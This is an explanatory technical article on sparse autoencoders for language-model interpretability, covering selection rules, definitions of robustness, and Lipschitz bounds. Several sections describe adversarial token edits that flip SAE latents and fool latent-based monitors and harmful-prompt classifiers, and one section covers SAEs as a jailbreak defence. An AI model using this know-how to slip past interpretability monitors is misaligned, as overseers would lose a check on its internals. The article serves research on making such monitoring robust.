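# Training sparse autoencoders to be robust to adversarial inputs

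## How a sparse autoencoder turns an activation into a list of latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of parts. A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it holds one vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model often used in experiments, this vector has 768 numbers. Few of the individual numbers in an activation have a meaning a person could name. An SAE has many more units, called latents, than the activation has numbers. For any one activation, it leaves nearly all the latents at zero, and the remaining few often respond to something recognisable, such as text in a particular language. The latents that are nonzero on a given input form its active set.

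Interpretability researchers take the set of active latents as a description of what the model represents at that point in the text, and some hope to use it to monitor models. This only works if the set stays the same when nothing important has changed, but *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work in which small changes to the input altered the latents. Each proposed remedy changes some step in computing the latents from the activation.

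### More features than dimensions

SAEs are wider than the activations they encode because of a hypothesis about how networks store information. Suppose that each property of the text that matters to the model, such as being in French or mentioning a dog, has its own direction in the space of activations. Call such a property a feature. An activation is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength:

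$$x = \sum_j f_j w_j$$

A space of $n$ dimensions can contain at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more than $n$ features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They used a network small enough to inspect, and trained it to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When all five features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

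The overlap has a price, which shows up when one tries to measure a single feature. If the directions have length 1, the dot product of the activation with $w_i$ is

$$w_i \cdot x = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

and the second term, the interference, comes from whatever other features happen to be present. Sparsity keeps it tolerable. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the simplest case: two features, each either present or absent, share a single dimension, one pointing right and the other left. A positive number means the first is present and a negative number means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel. If each appears independently on 1% of inputs, that happens once in ten thousand inputs, and a ReLU readout captures about 99% of each feature's variance. No purely linear readout gets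 beyond half.

Some overlap is unavoidable. Any three unit-length directions in a plane include a pair whose cosine is at least 0.5 in absolute value. In hundreds of dimensions the overlap can be much smaller, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

It is less certain how far real language models work this way. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what carries over from their toy networks. Shi and colleagues point out that the usual symptom, single neurons that respond to several unrelated things, also appears when a network stores its features along perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. Nobody knows how many features a trained model has, and the people training an SAE choose its width. It therefore helps to distinguish features, which belong to the model, from latents, which belong to the SAE. Whether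 a given latent matches a feature needs its own evidence.

### Encoder and decoder

The first half of an SAE, the encoder, computes one score for each latent:

$$s = W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far the activation extends along it, shifted by a bias. A selection rule $\sigma$ then turns scores into latents, $z = \sigma(s)$, setting most of them to zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from what remains:

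$$\hat{x} = \sum_i z_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each latent $i$ has one decoder direction $d_i$, and these directions are the dictionary. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 directions on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of up to 16 million directions on GPT-4.

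The encoder computes the latents with a single matrix multiplication. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) call this amortized inference. The older method runs an optimization for every input to find its best sparse code.

### The selection rules

Three rules account for most SAEs. ReLU keeps every positive score:

$$z_i = \max(0, s_i)$$

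JumpReLU keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold $\theta_i > 0$, which training sets separately for each latent:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } s_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold exists because of interference. When a feature is absent, its latent's score is often slightly above zero, and ReLU lets these false positives through. A negative bias would remove them, but it would also lower the score of every latent that should be active. JumpReLU sets scores below the threshold to zero without changing the rest. Before the function was used in SAEs, Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019) proposed it in *JumpReLU* as a replacement for ReLU in already trained networks, to make them harder to fool with some loss of accuracy.

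TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores, whatever their size:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } s_i \ge \tau_k(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\tau_k(s)$ is the $k$-th largest score on this input. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) writes TopK this way, which makes it also a threshold, but one that changes with the input. Most implementations also apply a ReLU, which removes any negative scores. Gao and colleagues found that the ReLU made no visible difference to training, since the top $k$ scores are almost always positive.

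Under ReLU and JumpReLU, whether a latent is active depends only on its own score. As Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) describe in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, the activations that switch a latent on therefore fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Under TopK, whether a latent is active also depends on the other latents' scores, and the region for each latent is a wedge whose walls lie where two scores tie. A latent can therefore become inactive without any change in its own score, because another latent's score has risen above it.

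A popular variant combines the two kinds of rule. During training, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) keeps the $n \times k$ largest scores across a batch of $n$ activations, so some inputs get more latents than others. After training, a fixed threshold shared by all latents replaces this rule, so the SAE people use is a JumpReLU SAE. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still trains all its SAEs this way, so anyone testing the stability of such a model has to specify which of the two rules they used.

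### Training loss, L0 and explained variance

Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and any thresholds to reduce a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises codes that are not sparse, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The two trade off, since more active latents nearly always allow a better reconstruction.

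The choice of $S$ depends on the selection rule. ReLU SAEs usually use the sum of the latent values, called the L1 penalty, which gives a smooth signal for training. Because this penalty grows with the size of the latent values, training pushes them all below what the best reconstruction needs, an effect called shrinkage. Halving every latent and doubling every decoder direction would also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so the decoder directions are held at length 1 during training. TopK SAEs need no penalty because $k$ already fixes the number of active latents.

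For JumpReLU, Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise the number of active latents directly. A tiny change in a threshold changes this count only if it crosses a score, so the count's gradient with respect to the threshold is zero almost everywhere. But the average loss over many activations changes smoothly with the threshold. The researchers estimate its slope from the scores that fall within a very narrow window around the threshold, weighing how much those borderline latents contribute to the reconstruction against the penalty $\lambda$ for keeping them active.

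Latents in large SAEs can also go dead, meaning they stop activating altogether. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents went dead without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder's rows to the decoder's directions and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to model the remaining error.

Two numbers summarise the outcome. L0 is the average number of active latents per input, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures:

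$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. An SAE that always returned the mean would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1.

Neither number measures whether the SAE has learned the right dictionary. In an experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on them. JumpReLU SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the true directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any dictionary direction. One could not have predicted this failure from explained variance alone. A TopK SAE in the same setting found nearly all of the true directions.

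Researchers also commonly test an SAE's fidelity to the language model by replacing the activation with the reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE retains 98.2% of GPT-4's performance, where 0% is the model's performance with the activation deleted entirely. But the patched model predicts text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget.

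### A worked example in two dimensions

Take an activation with only two numbers and an SAE with three latents, whose dictionary is

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0.6, 0.8), \qquad d_3 = (-0.6, 0.8)$$

All three directions have length 1. The first two have a cosine of 0.6, so they overlap considerably. Let the encoder rows equal the decoder directions and set all biases to zero. For the activation $x = (0.9, 0.42)$ the scores are

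$$s_1 = 0.9, \qquad s_2 = 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.42 = 0.876, \qquad s_3 = -0.54 + 0.336 = -0.204$$

The first two are nearly tied, and the rules disagree about what to do with them.

| Selection rule | Code $(z_1, z_2, z_3)$ | Active set | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 1$ | (0.9, 0, 0) | latent 1 | (0.9, 0) | 0.176 |
| JumpReLU, every $\theta_i = 0.88$ | (0.9, 0, 0) | latent 1 | (0.9, 0) | 0.176 |
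| ReLU, no bias | (0.9, 0.876, 0) | latents 1 and 2 | (1.426, 0.701) | 0.355 |

TopK and JumpReLU both activate only latent 1 here, but for different reasons. TopK drops latent 2 because its score is 0.024 lower than latent 1's, while JumpReLU drops it because its score is 0.004 below the threshold. If the activation were 10% longer in the same direction, every score would also grow by 10%. TopK would still activate only latent 1, but JumpReLU would activate both.

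ReLU uses more latents and still reconstructs worse because of interference between the two directions. The activation is exactly $0.585\, d_1 + 0.525\, d_2$. Each score includes its own direction's coefficient plus 0.6 times the other's ($0.9 = 0.585 + 0.6 \times 0.525$), so a decoder that adds both scores back overshoots. A trained SAE has biases to correct for this. Subtracting 0.3 from every score would give latents of 0.6 and 0.576 and an error below 0.004. But the same bias would distort an activation that contains $d_1$ alone at strength 1. Latent 1 would be 0.7, and latent 2 would still be active at 0.3 even though the activation contains no $d_2$.

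### Where a disturbance can enter

An attacker can try to change the set of active latents in two ways. The first is to change the tokens that go into the language model, by swapping a word or rewording a sentence. These edits can't be arbitrarily small because text changes in whole tokens. The model's layers determine how far the activation moves, both at the edited token and at those that follow. The second is to leave the text alone and add a vector $\delta$ to the activation, so that the SAE encodes $x + \delta$. This change can be arbitrarily small and can point in any direction, including directions that no text would produce.

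Robustness results for perturbed activations do not automatically apply to perturbed text, or vice versa. A proof that the active set stays the same for every perturbation $\delta$ of the activation up to some length covers a reworded sentence only if the rewording moves the activation by less than that length, which has to be measured. Conversely, an SAE may fail on a tiny $\delta$ that never arises from real text.

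Erichson and colleagues reserve the term "adversarial example" for an input changed so slightly that people may not notice, but enough to change a network's prediction. For an SAE, a disturbance is adversarial when someone has searched the permitted small changes for one that alters which latents are active. This is a harsher test than random noise or a chance rewording.

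## What it means for a latent to be robust

A small disturbance can shift the values in an SAE's code, change which latents are active, or turn a particular latent of interest on or off. Papers on SAE robustness use "robust" to mean resistant to any one of these changes, and an SAE can resist one but not another.

### Codes, sets and single latents

Let $x$ be the original activation and $x'$ the disturbed one. Write $z(x)$ for the code and $A(x)$ for the active set.

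Code stability limits how far the whole code can move compared with the activation:

$$\lVert z(x') - z(x) \rVert \le L\, \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

The encoder's Lipschitz constant is the smallest $L$ such that, for every pair of activations, the encoder's outputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the activations. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves an upper bound on this constant for a new type of SAE.

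Set stability requires the same latents to be active before and after:

$$A(x') = A(x)$$

Latent stability concerns a single latent $i$, which must be active on both activations or on neither:

$$z_i(x') > 0 \iff z_i(x) > 0$$

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) and *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measure how often a latent that is active on one passage of text is also active on another with the same meaning. This half of robustness is paraphrase retention, which both papers call feature sensitivity.

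Set stability means latent stability for every latent. Code stability is different, as the three-latent SAE from the worked example shows. In the ReLU version without a bias, moving the activation from $(0.8, 0.59)$ to $(0.8, 0.61)$ raises the score of latent 3 from −0.008 to 0.008, which switches the latent on. The code moves by only 0.018, less than the activation does, but the active set changes. If the activation doubles instead, every latent value doubles and the active set stays the same.

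JumpReLU can fail on both counts. At $x = (0.9, 0.42)$, with every threshold at 0.88, latent 2's score is 0.004 below its threshold. Moving the activation by 0.01 in the direction $d_2$ raises the score to 0.886 and the latent's value from 0 to 0.886, so the code moves about 89 times as far as the activation. Latent 1 stays active throughout, so monitoring it alone would not reveal the change.

Which kind of stability matters depends on how the latents are used. A monitor that raises an alarm when one latent fires needs that latent to be stable, but the other latents can change. A classifier trained on all the latent values can probably tolerate a few weak latents turning on or off, and code stability is closer to what it needs. Someone who reads the active latents as a description of the text needs set stability, or something close to it.

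### Robustness without fidelity is worthless

An encoder that returns the same code for every activation satisfies all three definitions with $L = 0$, but it is useless because its explained variance can't exceed 0.

There are less obvious ways for an SAE to score well without being more robust. Shrinking the latents and lengthening the decoder directions to match lowers the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. It also lowers the Lipschitz constant, so the constant means little unless the decoder directions have a fixed length. Dead latents and latents that are active on every input are perfectly stable, so averaging over all latents makes an SAE with many of either look more robust than it is.

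*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a true map from texts to concepts exists, and its definition of robustness counts two kinds of failure. An encoder fails in the first way when two texts have nearly the same concepts but very different codes, and in the second way when their concepts are far apart but their codes are nearly the same. A constant encoder, which gives every text the same code, never fails in the first way but fails in the second on every pair of unrelated texts.

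Nobody has the true map, so researchers use reconstruction instead. A claim that one SAE is more robust than another is informative only if the two have similar L0 and explained variance, or if researchers also report the differences.

### Robust latents and robust models

"Robust" has another meaning when the SAE is a working part of the language model. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* tests SAEs as a defence against jailbreaks, inputs written to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The researchers patched a pretrained SAE's reconstruction into one intermediate layer of each of six open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They left the weights unchanged and gave the attackers full access to the modified models.

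The median success rate across the six models fell from 55.0% to 19.05% for an attack that uses the model's gradients, and from 19.35% to 9.7% for one that doesn't. But on harmful requests with no attack attached, the 8B Llama model complied more often with the SAE in place (26.1%) than without it (18.8%).

None of this measures whether the latents stay the same. A model can keep refusing even if its set of active latents changes completely, or comply with a harmful request when that set barely changes. In one ablation that does bear on fidelity, attacks written against the unmodified Gemma 2 9B succeeded 0.9% of the time when the inserted SAE had an L0 of 11, and 21.2% of the time at an L0 of 310. The researchers attribute this to the tighter bottleneck of a sparser code. But an SAE with so low an L0 may also discard information the model needs for ordinary work.

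### Which changes should leave a latent alone?

None of the three definitions specifies which disturbances a latent should be robust to. For a vector added to the activation, researchers can set a maximum length. For text, they have to decide which edits preserve the meaning, and that is harder.

Li and colleagues use edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. They assume that the distance between two texts' concepts always lies between two fixed multiples of their edit distance. But changing "the film is good" to "the movie is good" takes one edit, and so does changing it to "the film is bad". The lower limit requires the synonym to change the concepts by some minimum amount, and the upper limit must allow a reversal of meaning. Constants that satisfy both may exist, but they would let a one-token edit change the concepts by almost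 any amount.

A latent that represents a particular word should change when that word is replaced. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) change a sentence about Maya buying concert tickets so that Olivia buys them. A latent for the name Maya should switch off, while latents for women's first names and for buying tickets should stay on. Set stability is the wrong criterion for this edit, since an SAE that kept the same set of active latents would have missed the new name. Mei and Ma reduce the problem by reading the code at the end of a phrase that the edit leaves intact, although the model may still carry information there about who bought the tickets.

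Changes of tone raise the same difficulty, but it is easier to overlook. "Could you possibly close the window?" and "Shut that window" ask for the same thing, so a careless test would treat them as paraphrases, yet a latent for polite requests should be active only on the first. A rewording is a fair test of a latent only if it preserves the property that the latent responds to. Tian and colleagues come close to this standard by having a language model write new texts that share the properties of a latent's own activating examples. Human raters confirmed that the texts on which latents failed to activate did resemble those examples.

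Some edits add meaning without removing any. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one would expect "yellow shovel" to keep the latents for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this with 200 nouns and up to five compatible adjectives each, comparing the latents active on the noun itself. Typically 20–60% of the noun's original latents disappeared, with more lost as adjectives accumulated. A TopK SAE can't pass this test because its $k$ is fixed, so it can't add latents without dropping others. But the main results come from JumpReLU SAEs, which don't fix the number of active latents. Among lost latents that the same SAE had detected at earlier layers, about 80% had scores on the noun that were close to zero, and few had strongly negative scores. The paper's definition of "close" is broad, covering everything from the threshold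 down to the same distance below zero.

For edits like these a reasonable requirement is one-sided: latents whose property is still present should stay active, and new ones may join them.

### What one replaced token does

The main evidence that SAE latents need to be made more robust comes from a paper by Li and colleagues at a 2026 computational linguistics conference. They tested JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and a TopK SAE on Llama 3 8B. The SAEs had between 16,000 and 131,000 latents.

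The short texts came from four datasets, each with two contrasting groups: harmful instructions and harmless questions; business and sports headlines; positive and negative film reviews; and sentences about the arts and about science. For each combination of model, SAE and dataset, the researchers picked 200 pairs of unrelated texts whose codes overlapped by less than 30% (35% for the smallest model). To summarize each text in one activation, they appended "The previous sentence is about" and encoded the activation at the last token.

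The attacker could replace one token of the text or append one. An automated search uses the model's gradients to propose tokens likely to change the code, tries them, and keeps the best. The researchers ran the search separately at every position and averaged the results. An attacker who could choose the best position would do at least as well as this average.

The researchers scored overlap as the share of the $k$ strongest latents that two texts have in common. After the attack, a text shared only about 20–30% of its strongest latents with the original, roughly the same overlap as between unrelated texts in the pairs the researchers chose. In one case, replacing "Depot" in the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" with the name of an iPhone programming component reduced the overlap to 23.8%. The attack could also nearly double a text's overlap with a chosen unrelated text.

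Li and colleagues then attacked individual latents, five per text. The attack could change the state of over 60% of them, and about 90% when it aimed to switch a latent off. It consistently failed only when it tried to switch on the latents with the lowest values. They attribute these failures to dead latents, and if they are right, this kind of robustness is worthless.

For comparison, they had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of each text with one token replaced by a synonym. Average overlap with the original fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the SAE, and was slightly lower for the wider SAE in both Gemma models. However, none of the selected individual latents changed state.

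So the same edits broke set stability but not latent stability, at least for the latents tested. The choice of latents probably explains much of the difference. The researchers selected the latents with the highest or lowest values on the text, which are the least likely to cross a threshold when the activation moves a little. The turnover must have come from weaker latents. Some of it may not be latents switching on or off, because the researchers set $k$ by the number of latents active on the comparison text, so under JumpReLU a latent can drop out of the top $k$ and still be active.

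Mei and Ma got milder results for replaced words, across 27 pretrained SAEs on eight language models. Their average overlap was 0.78, but they use a different scale, the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared latents by the number active on either text. If two active sets are the same size and share a fraction $o$ of their members, the index is

$$J = \frac{o}{2 - o}$$

so 0.78 corresponds to sharing about 87%, and Li and colleagues' 66–73% to an index of about 0.49–0.57. Differences in models and in where the two teams read the code could account for the gap.

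It is less clear how much harm this turnover does. Mei and Ma trained linear classifiers on the latents of two SAEs to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, then froze the classifiers and altered the prompts without any adversarial search. In every setting, the classifiers still scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 90% of the time. But between 4.2% and 9.5% of individual decisions changed, which would matter to anyone using such a classifier as an alarm.

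### How far did the activation move?

Li and colleagues conclude that their attacks change the SAE's code without notably affecting the language model's own activations. If so, the problem is in the encoder, and a better one could fix it. Their main evidence comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations to detect one concept per dataset, such as whether a prompt is harmful. Every probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. After the attacks, the share of texts on which a probe missed its concept rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset it didn't rise at all.

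This is weaker evidence than it looks. A linear probe computes a single number, $w \cdot x + b$, and compares it to a cutoff. Gemma 2 9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so they can shift any distance in the 3,583 dimensions perpendicular to $w$ without changing that number. The search also wasn't designed to fool the probe. The results show that one concept per dataset usually survived, but they don't bound how far the rest of the activation moved.

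The researchers also asked the models to summarise the altered texts, and the inserted tokens rarely appeared in the summaries. This check is also coarse, because a model can leave an odd word out of a summary and still represent it internally, and a faithful SAE should then have active latents for it.

The distance matters because it limits what any encoder can do. Suppose an SAE reconstructs both $x$ and $x'$ to within an error of length $\varepsilon$. If the two codes are identical, so are the two reconstructions, and the triangle inequality gives

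$$\lVert x' - x \rVert \le 2\varepsilon$$

If the activation has moved further than that, the code has to change or the reconstruction has to get worse.

Set stability is less strict because it allows the values of the active latents to change. The two reconstructions can then differ, but only along the dictionary directions in the shared active set. The part of the shift perpendicular to all of those directions must still have length at most $2\varepsilon$. With 50 active latents, these directions span at most 50 of the 3,584 dimensions, and a shift towards something the original text didn't contain will mostly fall outside that span.

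These limits are loose for current SAEs. At an explained variance of 80%, the typical error is about 45% of an activation's typical distance from the mean, so $2\varepsilon$ is about 89% of that distance. Two unrelated activations are typically separated by about 141% of it. An encoder could in principle give the same code to activations that are quite far apart, but only if its errors on both were close to $\varepsilon$.

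Li and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with two explanations. The activation may have barely moved while latents near their thresholds flipped, which a better encoder could prevent. Or an out-of-place token may have moved the activation a long way, and the code correctly reflected the change. Some of their findings support the second explanation. Attacks meant only to disrupt the code worked better at deeper layers. The researchers attribute this to changes in the language model's representations, where small edits can have disproportionate effects, and not to the SAEs. Attacks written for one model also kept some of their effect on other models, which have entirely different SAEs.

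Mei and Ma's results on added context support the same conclusion. When they put an unrelated sentence or a competing instruction in front of a prompt, or wrapped the prompt in extra formatting, the Jaccard index fell to between 0.36 and 0.39, even though they compared the same tokens. When they then blocked Pythia-70M, a very small language model, from attending to the added text, the change in the most responsive latents shrank to 5.5% of its original size for unrelated sentences and 9.6% for competing instructions. Nearly all of the change had therefore come from information that the language model carried over from the added text. This places the cause upstream of the SAE, but it still doesn't establish how far the activations moved.

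A direct test would compare the distance between the clean and attacked activations with the distances between paraphrases and between unrelated texts. If the attack moves the activations far, the remaining option is to change the language model, for instance by adversarial training (training it on inputs chosen to make it fail). *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that an SAE trained on the activations of an adversarially trained model had 2.65% lower squared error than one trained on those of a standard model, but lower error alone doesn't make the latents more stable.

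## Limiting how fast the encoder's output can change

If unstable codes come from the encoder and not from the language model, an obvious remedy is to limit how much the encoder's output can change when its input changes slightly. If an encoder has a Lipschitz constant of 2, moving the activation by 0.01 in any direction moves the code by at most 0.02. This guarantee holds against every attack, including ones not yet invented. In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022) give this as their reason for wanting guarantees, since attackers have broken defences for other kinds of model when those defences were supported only by experiments.

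### The constant of a ReLU encoder

Write $w_i$ for latent $i$'s row of the encoder matrix. A shift $\delta$ in the activation changes the latent's score by $w_i \cdot \delta$. ReLU never enlarges a difference between two scores, so the latent changes by no more than its score does:

$$|z_i(x+\delta) - z_i(x)| \le |w_i \cdot \delta| \le \lVert w_i \rVert\, \lVert \delta \rVert$$

The same reasoning applied to all the latents at once gives

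$$\lVert z(x+\delta) - z(x) \rVert \le \lVert W_{\text{enc}}\, \delta \rVert \le \lVert W_{\text{enc}} \rVert_2\, \lVert \delta \rVert$$

where $\lVert W_{\text{enc}} \rVert_2$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector.

In the three-latent example, every encoder row has length 1, so no single latent can change faster than the activation. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^\top W_{\text{enc}}$ is diagonal with entries 1.72 and 1.28, so the spectral norm of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is $\sqrt{1.72} \approx 1.31$, and the whole code can change at most 1.31 times as fast as the activation. The code reaches this limit at $(0.5, 1)$, for example, where all three latents are active. Moving the activation 0.1 to the right from there changes the latents by 0.1, 0.06 and −0.06, which moves the code by 0.131.

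The bound grows with the width of the dictionary. If the encoder has $m$ rows of length 1 in $n$ dimensions, its spectral norm is at least $\sqrt{m/n}$, which is about 6 for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. Most of this norm comes from latents that are rarely active together. While the active set stays the same, only the rows of active latents affect how fast the output can change. At $x = (0.9, 0.42)$, latent 3 is off, and the other two rows have a spectral norm of $\sqrt{1.6} \approx 1.26$.

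Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, turn this observation into a guarantee. They pick a set of inactive units, compute a radius within which those units provably stay inactive, and use the norm of the remaining matrix to bound how fast the output can change within that radius. Picking a larger set lowers the norm but also shrinks the radius. For ordinary ReLU networks, they report a two- to threefold improvement over the global constant. SAEs have far fewer active units and might gain more, but the bound would hold only for shifts too small to activate the latents left out of the calculation.

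### Capping the norm

Training can limit the encoder's norm with a penalty or a hard cap. The penalty adds a multiple of the sum of squared encoder weights to the loss. That sum is never smaller than the squared spectral norm, so reducing it also tightens the bound. The cap rescales the encoder matrix whenever its spectral norm exceeds a limit.

Barrett and colleagues use a third technique, Björck orthonormalization, which repeatedly replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

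$$W\left(I + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(I - W^\top W)\right)$$

The singular values of a matrix are its stretching factors along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is the spectral norm. Each pass turns a singular value $\sigma$ into $\sigma(3 - \sigma^2)/2$, which pushes it towards 1. The example encoder's 1.31 would become 0.84, then 0.96, then 0.998. Multiplying the resulting matrix by a chosen number sets the layer's constant.

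None of these techniques works if the decoder can grow while the encoder shrinks. Dividing the example encoder by 10 and multiplying the decoder by 10 lowers the constant from 1.31 to 0.131, but latent 3 still switches on at exactly the same activations, and a classifier that reads the latents can make the same decisions with weights ten times as large. This rescaling leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so training under a norm penalty will tend to drift towards it.

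Fixing every decoder direction at length 1 blocks this rescaling, but splitting a latent into copies has a similar effect. Suppose 100 copies replace one latent, each with the same decoder direction and a hundredth of the original encoder row. Their contributions add up to the original one, so the reconstruction doesn't change. Each copy changes 100 times more slowly than the original did, and together they move the code a tenth as far in Euclidean distance. The L1 penalty doesn't discourage this because the latent values still sum to the same total. The duplication does raise L0, so a fixed $k$ or a penalty on the number of active latents would discourage it.

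Both tricks leave one quantity alone or make it worse: the product of the encoder's constant $L$ and the decoder's spectral norm,

$$\kappa = L\, \lVert D \rVert_2$$

where $D$ is the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions. It bounds how fast the reconstruction can move when the activation does. When comparing two SAEs, $\kappa$ is a safer number to report than $L$.

### An earlier attempt with variational autoencoders

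Barrett and colleagues capped both halves of the network, which closes the loophole. They worked with variational autoencoders (VAEs), in which the encoder produces a mean and a spread for each latent and the decoder works from a random sample. An attacker changes an input image slightly so that the VAE reconstructs a different one. Because of the sampling, the guarantee is a matter of probability. It gives a length $R$ such that, for any shorter change to any input, the reconstruction moves by at most $r$ with a probability greater than $\epsilon$:

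$$R \ge \frac{1}{b} \sqrt{(1-\epsilon)\left(\frac{r}{a}\right)^2 - 4\lVert \sigma \rVert^2}$$

Here $a$ is the decoder's constant, $b$ is the constant of the encoder's mean, and $\sigma$ holds the latents' spreads, which the researchers fix in advance. With their settings of $r = 8$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\lVert \sigma \rVert = 0.1$, the formula gives a radius of 0.22 when both constants are 5 and 0.05 when both are 10.

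They trained small VAEs with ten latents on images of handwritten digits and of clothing. The true radius, which they estimated by attacking the models, was always larger than the guaranteed one, often much larger. On the digits, every capped VAE they compared was more robust on average than a standard VAE. The useful constants lay between about five and ten. Below that range reconstruction was too poor, and above it the capped models were about as robust as uncapped ones. Within the range, more robust models reconstructed images somewhat less well.

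The caps also spread the latents over a much wider region than in a standard VAE. This is probably because a decoder whose output can change only so fast needs distant codes to produce different images. Increasing the weight of the loss term that pulls the latents towards a standard distribution reduced the spread.

These results only partly apply to SAEs. A VAE code has no active set, because all ten latents are nonzero on every input. The capped networks also use an activation function called GroupSort, which reorders the scores within small groups and sets none of them to zero. It preserves distances well, but it can't produce a sparse code.

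### TopK and JumpReLU have no finite constant

The bound for ReLU relies on ReLU never enlarging differences between its inputs. JumpReLU can enlarge them. With the thresholds at 0.88, latent 2's jump moved the code about 89 times as far as the activation moved. No choice of weights prevents such jumps, and because the starting activation can be arbitrarily close to the threshold, the ratio between the two movements has no upper limit. Scaling down the encoder weights and the threshold together makes the jump smaller but doesn't remove it.

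Under TopK, the code jumps when two scores tie. In the example with $k = 1$, latents 1 and 2 both score 0.9 at the activation $(0.9, 0.45)$. Moving from $(0.9, 0.449)$ to $(0.9, 0.451)$ switches latent 1 off and latent 2 on. This changes the code by 1.27 and the activation by 0.002, a ratio of more than 600.

*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) contains a geometric result that explains the difference. ReLU sends a vector of scores to the nearest vector without negative entries, and TopK sends it to the nearest vector with at most $k$ nonzero entries. The set of vectors without negative entries is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. Moving two points to the nearest members of a convex set never pushes them further apart. The set of TopK outputs isn't convex. With $k = 1$, it contains $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ but not their midpoint $(0.5, 0.5)$, and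 a tiny change to the input $(1, 1)$ can move the output from near $(1, 0)$ to near $(0, 1)$. JumpReLU combines a shifted ReLU with a step, which makes its output jump too.

A sparse selection rule can avoid jumps if the set of codes it chooses from is convex. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) uses a rule called sparsemax, which picks the nearest vector whose entries are nonnegative and sum to 1. It does this by subtracting the same amount from every score and setting any negative results to zero. The example scores of 0.9, 0.876 and −0.204 become 0.512, 0.488 and 0. If latent 2's score rose past latent 1's, both values would change smoothly. But because the entries always sum to 1, the code loses the activation's overall strength.

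Rajamanoharan and colleagues adopted JumpReLU because it leaves strong scores unshrunk. Any function that is zero up to $\theta$ and equals the score above it must jump by $\theta$ at the threshold. One could replace the jump with a steep ramp that rises from 0 to $\theta$ as the score goes from $\theta - h$ to $\theta$. The latent would then change at most $\theta / h$ times as fast as its score. A wider ramp lowers this limit but lets in more of the weak false positives that the threshold was meant to remove.

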